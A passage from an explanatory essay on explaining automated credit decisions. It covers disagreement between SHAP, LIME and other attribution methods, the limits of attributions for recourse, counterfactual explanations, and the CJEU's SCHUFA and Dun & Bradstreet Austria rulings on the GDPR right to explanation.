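| Belongs to the smallest set of answers that guarantees refusal | Yes | No | Yes |

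Without the long credit history, the applicant would lose 20 points, but the history contributes nothing to the gap because the reference person has a long one too. In the third row, which is about sufficiency, low income and high debt together lead to refusal whatever the credit history, but neither does alone. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct until someone has specified which properties the attribution should have.

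Patel found signs of the same difference when grouping ages into bands. Larger changes in the prediction came with larger changes in SHAP's attribution for age (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76), while for LIME the correlation was only about 0.10. We would expect LIME's correlation to be weaker if the constant term in its linear model absorbs a general rise or fall in the scores. Patel adds that LIME's sampling noise may also hide a real effect, but did not separate the two explanations.

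Methods that measure contributions can still disagree. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how the methods treat interactions and how they fill in absent features when features are correlated. The invented lender shows the effect of interactions. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, learning only that an applicant has high debt lowers the expected score from 50 to 40, a contribution of −10. Learning it last, after income and history, lowers the expected score from 45 to 30, a contribution of −15. SHAP averages the contributions over all the orders, which gives −12.5.

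Herbinger and colleagues prove that methods which fill in absent features the same way can differ only because of interactions between features. To reduce this disagreement, they split the population into regions where interactions and correlations have little influence. Among low-income applicants alone, all three calculations give −15 for high debt. As with other cohort explanations, low income then receives an attribution of zero, so the attributions explain only why the applicant scored lower than other people with low income.

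### When disagreement points to a fault

A data scientist in the 2022 interviews described a loan denial for which one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another a negative one, and called this a clear disagreement. If the applicant had never been bankrupt, both explanations could be right. One could be reporting a slope, which would be positive because a bankruptcy would make denial more likely, while the other reported the contribution of the applicant's clean record, which would be negative because it made denial less likely. If the applicant had been bankrupt, both values should normally be positive, and opposite signs would need investigating.

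Disagreement most clearly indicates a fault when two programs are supposed to compute the same quantity, as Sarpong and Commey note is the case for Kernel SHAP and an exact Shapley calculation. If Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP give clearly different values for the same model, background data and way of filling in absent features, one of them has too few samples, a wrong setting or a programming error. A lender can also check that the SHAP values add up to the right total and that LIME's linear model fits the scores near the applicant.

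Other conflicts may expose a weakness in the model. *XALIGN* (2026) compares Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME on datasets including German Credit. It recommends investigating disagreement before acting on a prediction, since possible causes include sparse data and locally unstable model behaviour. It also treats agreement among the three methods as a sign of a robust explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Tree SHAP and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP and LIME also run the model on altered copies of an applicant's data, so one unreliable score for an unrealistic copy can distort both explanations.

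### When the lender chooses the explanation

A developer looking for faults can use several correct explanations side by side. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that having several to choose from defeats the purpose of an explanation when the people giving and receiving it have opposed interests. A bank that refuses a loan expects that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that makes this difficult.

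Bordt and colleagues argue that the law requires explanations so that people can contest a decision or do better next time, which they can do only if the explanation is true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Any account of how much each feature mattered depends on the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, all of which the bank chooses. An outsider can rule out absurd choices but cannot prove that a plausible one is wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for holding the bank to account, and may do harm by making an arbitrary decision look objective.

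They illustrate each choice with an experiment. For one person in US income data, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of 12 features, while another method ranked the ninth feature highest. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94 percent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions agreed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also reports different SHAP attributions for models that make the same predictions. On breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues could hardly tell the SHAP explanations of an accurate classifier from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

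The invented lender can likewise choose whom to compare the refused applicant with. Comparing the applicant with the person who scores 80 makes low income the main reason. If the lender worried about seeming to penalise poorer people, it could instead choose the low-income person who scores 60 and truthfully report that high debt accounts for the whole gap. Whoever controls a model can also make its attributions misleading.

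The experiments show how much freedom a lender has in choosing an explanation, but they do not measure how often lenders use that freedom. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models that people can read directly, but they knew of no research that had tested such models when the parties have opposing interests.

### Fixing the choices in advance

One reply is that the lender can commit to a procedure before it knows whom it will refuse. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that describe how an application would have to change to reverse the decision. It defines cherry-picking relative to a specification of the model, the data, the explanation method and the rule for ranking candidate explanations, fixed independently of the result. A lender could do the same for attributions by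 recording the background data, the treatment of absent features, the number of samples and the random seed. An auditor with access to the model could then rerun the procedure and notice any departure from it. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist for researchers includes many of the same choices.

Committing in advance prevents the lender from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but the lender could still commit to a convenient reference person for everybody, so the choices also need a justification. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) look for that justification in the purpose of the explanation. Their example is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons a lender gives a refused applicant. The procedure compares the applicant with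 an approved reference profile, uses the Shapley rule to divide the gap among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the applicant needs to know where the application fell short. This narrows the choice, but references near the threshold can still give different attributions. The invented lender approves anyone who scores at least 50, and the only profile with exactly that score has high income, a short history and high debt. Compared with that profile, the refused applicant gets −40 for income, +20 for history and 0 for debt. The profile that scores 60 with low income is also close to the threshold, but using it as the reference attributes the whole gap to debt.

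Attribution methods also differ in how they divide an effect that features produce only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise a risk score by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet if the record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to defend using the Shapley rule here, but not that the rule is wrong.

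In response to the proposal for audits, Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model doesn't need the bank's explanations, because the examiner can test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups. They add that even with the source code and training data, the examiner could check only that an explanation is consistent with the model, because there is no standard for deciding which explanation is correct.

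This answer is convincing for finding discrimination, as Amsterdam's count of wrong flags showed. But a comparison of groups does not explain why a particular applicant's loan was refused. That applicant is better served by an explanation from a procedure that the lender fixed beforehand and an auditor has checked than by one the lender chose afterwards. The explanation is even more convincing if a regulator rather than the lender chose the reference.

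### What benchmarks use as the truth

Researchers have built benchmarks to find out which attribution method works best. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark modelled on software unit tests, notes that most existing metrics only compare methods with one another, because the true attributions are unknown. One way around this is to generate artificial data for which they are known. On such data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no method did best under all conditions, and it warns against choosing a method by reputation, as many participants in the 2022 study did.

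Artificial data solve only part of the problem, because a model whose formula is fully known, like the invented lender's, can still have several correct attributions. A benchmark that treats +40 as the true value for income will favour slope methods, and one that treats −30 as true will favour SHAP. Such tests are more useful for detecting clear errors. For example, if the user wants to know which entries the model used, a method is wrong to attribute any of the result to an address that the model ignores.

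Other benchmarks change some of the features and record how the model's output responds. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight such criteria and prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a second applicant to the invented lender has low income, a short history and high debt, and scores 10. The main reason is high debt in one explanation and the short history in another. Debt is the better reason if the test is to correct only the named problem, because correcting the debt raises the score by 30 and correcting the history raises it by 20. But if the test is to give only the named problem to the person who scores 80, history is better, because a short history lowers that score by 20 and high debt lowers it by only 10. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* had already compared such metrics on tabular data in 2023.

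Combining several metrics into one number can hide a flaw in one of them. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao et al., 2026) averages an explanation's stability and fidelity into a "trust score" and tests it on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar. For boosted trees, fidelity was about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, whether the researchers masked 3 features or 82, so the fidelity metric could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's extreme confidence.

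For a neural network, LIME had a higher trust score than SHAP, 0.81 against 0.73. Part of that score is fidelity, which is 1 minus the change in the prediction when the features ranked most important are masked. A high value therefore means that masking those features made little difference, but Ralinirina and colleagues interpret it as a large difference. Masking LIME's top three features changed the network's prediction by less than 2 percent on average, and masking SHAP's changed it by 16 percent. Reversing the fidelity part of the score puts SHAP ahead, 0.47 to 0.43.

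### Combining explanations

Averaging conflicting explanations to avoid choosing between them may produce a number that doesn't measure anything. For the refused applicant's income, a slope of +40 and a contribution of −30 average to +5, which suggests that income hardly matters, although both methods rank it first.

Vascotto and colleagues average attributions across models after putting them on a common scale and reversing the signs for any model that predicts the opposite outcome. They acknowledge that without a ground truth it is practically impossible to choose between conflicting explanations. They judge the average by how little its ranking of features changes when they alter a case slightly, which tests stability, not faithfulness.

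*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more closely about it. A lender might reasonably prefer such a model if it is equally accurate, since applicants would get similar reasons whichever method the lender used. But an auditor could not treat that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right, because the model was trained to produce it.

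## What an attribution cannot say about changing the outcome

If the reference person also has a low income, SHAP gives the refused applicant's income an attribution of 0, even though a high income would raise the applicant's score from 30 to 70 and reverse the refusal. The attribution explains the difference between the two people's scores, but the applicant wants to know what would happen if one of their answers changed.

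People who use attributions often assume that a feature's attribution shows how changing the feature would affect the outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. They prove that such conclusions can be wrong for every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

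### Reading an attribution as a test

Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 euros a year and wants to know whether the score rises or falls with income between 25,000 and 35,000 euros. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the score rises in this range and the alternative is that it falls. The applicant applies a rule to the attributions to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, such as "reject it if income's attribution is positive". The rule may be arbitrarily complicated and may involve chance, but its only information about the model is the attributions.

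Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the score does rise, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the score falls. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which the rule does worst. An applicant who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both measures. One who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two numbers add up to 1 for any such guess, and the theorem states that no rule can beat this:

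specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the background data must include some values outside the range in question. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to follow any pattern of interest inside the range and straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The invented lender's yes-or-no questions do not meet the first assumption, so its zero for income illustrates the theorem but is not an instance of it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few distinct values.

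### Two models with one attribution

The proof constructs models that differ in exactly the way the applicant is asking about and still receive the same attribution. Suppose the score is a sum of separate parts for each feature, and the reference person earns 50,000 euros. For a complete and linear method, income's attribution is then the income part at 30,000 euros minus the income part at 50,000. Four possible models give these results:

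| Model | Points per extra 1,000 euros, from 25,000 to 35,000 | Points per extra 1,000 euros, from 35,000 to 50,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| B | −1 | +1/3 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −20 |
| D | +1 | −1 | +10 |

Earning 5,000 euros more would add 5 points under model A and subtract 5 under model B, but income's attribution is 0 in both. Any rule based only on that attribution must therefore treat A and B alike. If the rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability 0.3 when the attribution is 0, its specificity is at most 0.7, because of A, and its sensitivity is at most 0.3, because of B. These two limits add up to 1 whatever the probability. Conversely, models A, C and D behave identically in the range the applicant cares about but have three different attributions.

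Bilodeau and colleagues show that suitable slopes outside the range can produce any attribution. This is possible because the attribution uses a reference person, and so depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant. The plain gradient, or slope, does not. They prove that the gradient is enough to determine with certainty whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, whereas complete and linear methods still cannot guarantee better results than guessing.

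Because the theorem is about the worst model, the paper also calculates how often the sign of an attribution misleads across a simple class of models. Each model has the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution, and the attribution explains the output at x = 1. The paper reports that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, suppose n = 2, a = 1, and the background values are −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers. The slope at x = 1 is +1, so increasing x increases the output. But the attribution is −0.64, because the output is 0 at x = 1 and averages 0.64 over the background.

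But the proof leaves out the average of the background values, so the lower limit of a quarter is guaranteed only when that average is zero. If 60 percent of the background values are 1 and the rest are 0, the signs differ for about 15 percent of the models with n = 2.

### Tests on trained networks

Real networks might be better behaved than the models in the proof. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues used eight public data sets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of them image collections. They trained ten neural networks on each, with different random seeds, and explained 20 test cases per network. For each case they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in both directions and recorded the outputs, which gave them the true answers to two questions:

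- Recourse: does raising the feature lead to a higher output than lowering it? Recourse means steps a person can take to obtain a better decision.
- Spurious features: does the output respond noticeably to the feature? The threshold was the variation that 80 percent of comparable changes stayed below.

They then tried to answer the first question from the attribution's sign and size, and the second from its size alone, using 40 cut-offs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better but also failed in many cases. On the images, every method was about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough for a slope to remain informative over the whole range they tested.

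The recourse results depend partly on how the researchers read the attributions. If income raises the score in a linear model, people with above-average incomes get positive SHAP values and people with below-average incomes get negative ones. A single cut-off for everyone would give wrong answers for many of them, even though dividing each SHAP value by the person's distance from the average would recover the coefficient exactly. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with the average. Nobody is below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the attribution then always matches the sign of the coefficient. The experiments are good evidence against the common habit of reading a positive attribution as "more of this would help", but weaker evidence that no other reading would have worked on these networks.

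### What the user would have to know already

Attributions become more useful when the user knows something else about the model, such as that it is linear. If a linear model gives income an attribution of −20 for an applicant who earns 20,000 euros less than the reference person, each extra thousand euros adds 1 point to the score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) extends this to nearly linear models. It studies complete and linear attribution methods that also give zero to any feature the model never uses and similar attributions to similar models. For a smooth model, such a method's attributions are close to the slope multiplied by the distance from the reference. The possible error grows with the number of features and with the model's greatest curvature, which is how quickly its slopes can change.

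To use this result, the applicant would need the reference person's values and a limit on the curvature, which a list of attributions doesn't include. Even for a linear model, the calculation would not help with the zero attribution for income in the loan example, because the applicant and the reference person have the same income and so the distance is also zero.

A lender could instead guarantee that its score never falls as income rises. That would exclude models A, B and D, and the applicant would know the direction of the effect without any attribution. But the applicant still could not tell how much a particular raise would change the score. An attribution of −20 is consistent with a score that rises steadily as income goes from 30,000 to 50,000 euros, and with one that stays flat until 45,000.

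Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) build this dependence on prior knowledge into their definition of an informative explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the applicant's actual score. From these, they keep only the models that would also produce the explanation the applicant received. The explanation is informative if this second step can rule out some pattern of scores for a random sample of other people. Otherwise, the applicant could have drawn the same conclusions about other cases from the score alone.

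By this definition, SHAP with independent filling is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. To explain one applicant, SHAP uses the average score and the model's outputs for forms that share at least one exact value with the applicant. When features are continuous, other people almost never share an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore give a sample of other people any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Explaining more applicants does not help, because the tree can fit any finite number of explanations in the same way.

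Limiting the depth of the tree makes SHAP informative. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, even when the slopes have a known limit. They become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slopes can change. The proofs assume exactly computed explanations and a lender with good intentions, so better sampling or honest reporting would not remove the problem.

The positive results are weak. An explanation counts as informative even if it rules out very little, and Günther and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but far from sufficient. Their result for SHAP also covers only a single tree. A model that combines hundreds of shallow trees, as Rotterdam's did, can produce far more distinct scores, so telling people the depth limit might add little in practice.

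### When a zero falls on the feature that matters

Other critics have focused on Shapley values that are exactly zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, it outputs 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. In the case to be explained, both features are 1, so the output is 1.

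Changing the first feature would raise the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing the second would have no effect. But if all four combinations are equally common, the first feature's Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 0.25. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so its contributions average to 0. The second feature's Shapley value comes from its effect in cases where the first feature is 0. Létoffé and colleagues also construct smooth models with the same fault.

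One could object that Shapley values and the effect of a change measure different things, so they need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that users have justified Shapley values on the grounds that a feature without influence gets 0. The example is consistent with this, because the second feature influences the output in other cases. But it refutes the converse, that a feature with a value of 0 has no influence.

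Bhattacharjee and colleagues' work on shuffled records implies that a zero attribution has that meaning only if it also holds for artificial mixtures of people's data. A developer can check this, but an applicant with a single explanation cannot.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley rule but changing the value function. A group of features is worth 1 if its values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. In the loan model, where guaranteeing refusal requires both low income and high debt, income and debt get 1/2 each and credit history gets 0, and the calculation needs no reference person. A zero now means that the feature belongs to no minimal set of changes that would reverse the decision. The applicant still cannot learn from the values that either change alone would be enough, or how far a numerical feature must change.

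nuSHAP's developers tested it against SHAP on 11 data sets, comparing the top five features with a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. They report "essentially no correlation", but their averages range from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small data set of flowers. Low overlap is also to be expected when two methods measure different things, so it does not show how often SHAP misleads its users.

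### The case for using imperfect methods

The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends explanation methods such as SHAP on the grounds that nobody has a representative sample of real uses from which to judge whether they do more harm than good. It argues that finding a situation where a method misleads is not enough to reject it, and compares the methods to toasters, which can give people electric shocks but are still worth having. In its author's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model. The post also shows that if an analyst plots many people's SHAP values against a feature, the points follow the line of a linear model or the curve of an additive one.

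The plot recovers information that a single attribution lacks. Model A would give a person earning 35,000 euros an attribution of +5 for income and model B would give −5, so an analyst with both people's explanations could tell the two models apart. But joining the points assumes that the curve has no unexpected changes between them. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if the curves can be trees of any depth. A developer may accept this risk because they can test a suspicion on the model itself, and Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a rule of thumb for exploring data and debugging code. A refused applicant normally gets one explanation and has no way to test it.

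### Asking the model directly

The lender can measure the effect of a change by entering the changed form and reading the new score, instead of inferring it from an attribution. For the refused applicant, this takes three queries, one for each answer.

The lender cannot try every value of a numerical feature and might miss a change in the score that occurs only between two queried values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries still work if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose it changes by at most 1 point per thousand euros, and the lender wants to know whether a raise of up to 10,000 euros could ever move the score by at least 1 point. If it could, the score must differ from its present value over a stretch of at least 1,000 euros. A randomly chosen raise would land in that stretch at least 10 percent of the time, so 30 random queries would detect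 the effect with a probability of at least about 96 percent. Ten evenly spaced queries would be certain to detect it. If the score does not depend on income, every query returns the present score, so the lender would not detect an effect that isn't there.

Models built from decision trees have no such limit, because their scores jump at the income levels where the trees split. But the lender can read those levels from the trees. If the other answers stay the same, the score is constant between two neighbouring levels, so one query per interval is enough.

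Varying many features at once is harder, since the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would, over 90 percent of the time, detect an effect larger than 1 percent without false alarms, if the model is not too steep. That is a lot of queries, but only a third as many as each of Patel's Kernel SHAP explanations required.

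Querying works because the lender has first decided what it wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues draw the same lesson from their theorem and recommend defining the task precisely before choosing a method to address it. The main practical limitation is that the applicant needs the lender to run the queries or provide a tool for running them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a search, for example "you would have been approved if your debt had been low". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for automated decisions and discussed three uses for them: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future ones. In the usual formulation, the search looks for the smallest change v that alters the decision:

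minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

where x is the applicant's form and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. A counterfactual answers the applicant's question about changing the outcome more directly than an attribution does, and it needs no reference person. It does need a definition of "smallest".

Take the lender that refuses anyone whose monthly debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income, and an applicant who earns 3,000 euros and repays 1,500. All of the following changes lead to approval, and each is the smallest by some standard:

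| What counts as the smallest change | Monthly income | Monthly repayments |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance in euros | 3,103 | 1,241 |
| Shortest distance relative to typical variation (1,500 for income, 300 for repayments) | 3,600 | 1,440 |
| Repayments only | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Income only | 3,750 | 1,500 |

An applicant following the first row would mainly reduce repayments, while one following the second would mainly earn more. A lender that chooses the distance measure therefore has some of the same freedom as one that chooses SHAP's background data. Even with a fixed measure, counterfactuals can tie. In the three-question model, changing one answer, to either high income or low debt, reverses the refusal. Reporting several counterfactuals would let the applicant choose the easiest, but a long list is harder to use, and a model with many features may have thousands.

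Software may also fail to find the smallest change that would alter the decision. Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest cases with a different decision, from weak ones, which need not be the closest. A strong counterfactual is informative even for very complicated models, because it guarantees that every smaller change leaves the decision unchanged. A weak one shows the decision only at a single point, so if the lender tells an applicant that an income of 3,750 euros would be enough, a sufficiently erratic model could still reject them at 3,800.

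Günther and colleagues note that the programs used in practice search by rules of thumb and so produce the weak kind. The lender can reduce this problem by testing the model on values around the suggested change. For example, it could check that every income from 3,750 euros upwards leads to approval, and tell the applicant so.

### From the form to real life

A search over forms can recommend changes that nobody can make. If age is a feature, the closest approved applicant may be ten years younger. The lender can rule out changing such entries or shortening a credit history, but other restrictions depend on the person. Some applicants may not have enough savings to pay off a loan.

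Changing one fact in real life may also change others. In the three-question model, low debt would raise the refused applicant's score to 60. But suppose the applicant pays off the debt and closes their oldest account, so the lender records a short credit history. The score would then be 40, and the lender would refuse the loan again. The counterfactual correctly gave the model's score with the other answers unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for explaining a past score, but someone planning what to do next also needs to know how their circumstances affect one another.

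The model or its threshold may change before the applicant returns. If the lender raises the threshold from 50 to 65, an applicant who has reduced their debt and now scores 60 will be refused, although high income would still have been enough. Retraining can have the same effect by changing the weight of debt in the score. The lender could recommend changes that clear the threshold by a margin. This advice would be more likely to remain valid, but the applicant would have to do more. The lender could also promise to apply the old model and threshold for a fixed period to anyone who makes the recommended change, but it would then bear the risk of lending on a model it has replaced.

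## Credit scores before the European courts: SCHUFA and Dun &amp; Bradstreet

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives people a right to information about certain automated decisions, which can include the refusal of a loan. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this right includes an explanation of the decision itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled in two cases about credit bureaus, which collect data on people and supply scores to banks, landlords and phone companies. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court decided when a bureau's score counts as an automated decision, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it decided what the bureau then has to explain.

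### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. These are the provisions that matter for a refused loan:

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(h) | On request, the controller must disclose whether it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. If it does, it must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for the person. |
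| Article 22(1) | People have the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. |
| Article 22(2) | Such decisions are allowed if a contract makes them necessary, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. |
| Article 22(3) | Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. |
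| Recital 71 | The safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". |

The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, which is part of the introduction to an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles, but they are not binding and create no rights of their own.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) stressed this point in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguish between explaining how a system works in general and explaining how it reached a particular decision. Article 22(3) does not include explanations among its safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which require the controller to inform people around the time it obtains their data, usually before any decision has been made.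 They therefore conclude that Articles 13, 14 and 15 require only a general description of the system.

Selbst and Powles (2017) disagree in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful only if the recipient can understand it and use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubt that a general description of a system can be separated from an explanation of one decision. A model returns the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understands the system and knows the applicant's data can work out how it reached the result.

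That last argument holds for the invented lender with three yes-or-no questions. An applicant who has the formula can calculate the score of 30 and see which answers lowered it. The argument does not help much with a model like Rotterdam's, because a description of 500 trees that is short enough to read leaves out most of what a person needs to reconstruct one score. For such a model, the dispute matters in practice because, on the narrow reading, a lender might satisfy Article 15(1)(h) with a global list of important features that is the same for every applicant.

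### When a credit score is a decision

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Article 22 applies to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal or similarly significant effect. A lender cannot escape the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require more than "a token review". The article also applies outside credit. Rijo links it to an 825 million euro fine on Uber in 2026 and gives the deactivation of a driver by fraud software as a typical automated decision.

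Credit bureaus could reply to anyone who cited Article 22 that they only supply a number and the bank decides. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv. In a commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig writes that, as a result, the bank referred refused customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA referred them back to the bank.

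A loan applicant who had been turned down challenged this arrangement in case C-634/21. She had asked SCHUFA which data had influenced her score and how heavily. SCHUFA described its scoring in general terms but refused to reveal the calculation, which it regarded as a business secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner accepted that answer in June 2020, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

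The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role, meaning that the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, only the bank would have a duty to explain it, and the bank usually does not know how the credit bureau calculated the score.

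The Court did not say how often a bank must follow the score to draw strongly on it. The test was easy to meet in this case, because the German court that referred it had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. It would be harder to apply to a bank that refuses 60 of every 100 applicants with a low score and accepts the other 40 after looking at their salaries. The answer could then differ between applicants, since the score may have settled some of the 60 refusals and a low salary others.

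The ruling also left refused applicants to prove that the score was decisive, although only the bank knew how it had reached its decision.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. When CK asked the bureau for information, it sent her material suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The consumer-law commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls her unhappiness with the decision unsurprising.

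CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court and argued that it had nothing to add because the rest was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. The court noted that the company had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it arrived at her score.

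The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, found that the company had already done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
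- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these items.

Knowing that two factors have equal weight explains little about a refusal, as an invented example shows. A bureau rates a person's age and address from 0 to 100, averages the two ratings, and recommends a refusal if the result is below 50. An applicant rated 80 for age and 10 for address scores 45. Both factors have equal weight, but this is also true for an applicant with the opposite ratings, who is refused because of age. The ratings show that the first applicant's problem is the address. The intervals would show which addresses receive a 10, and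 the formula would let the applicant confirm that 80 and 10 give a score of 45. None of this could show that the bureau had treated other people in the same way, which is why the expert also wanted their scores.

### What the CJEU requires

The Court began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies between the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information and the Romanian version to relevant information, while the English and German terms can mean that the information is intelligible or has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. It also read "logic" broadly, to cover the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to obtain a result.

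The purpose of the right mattered more in the scholarly dispute. According to the Court, people need the information mainly to express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore found in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation has to cover both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned.

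This settles the main question against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. The Court used recital 71 to interpret a binding article, so the objection that a recital creates no rights does not affect the ruling. The Court's reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles, who had also judged the information by whether it lets people use their other rights.

Under paragraphs 58 to 61 of the judgment, the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data the controller used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, adds that the person must be able to understand how the controller used those data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. But a controller cannot refuse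 to explain a model because it is complicated.

The Court therefore required the first item on the expert's list, information about the data used, without adopting the list itself. It rejected the formula as a sufficient answer. It did not rule separately on the ratings and intervals, but a bureau that withheld both would have difficulty explaining how it reached a particular result.

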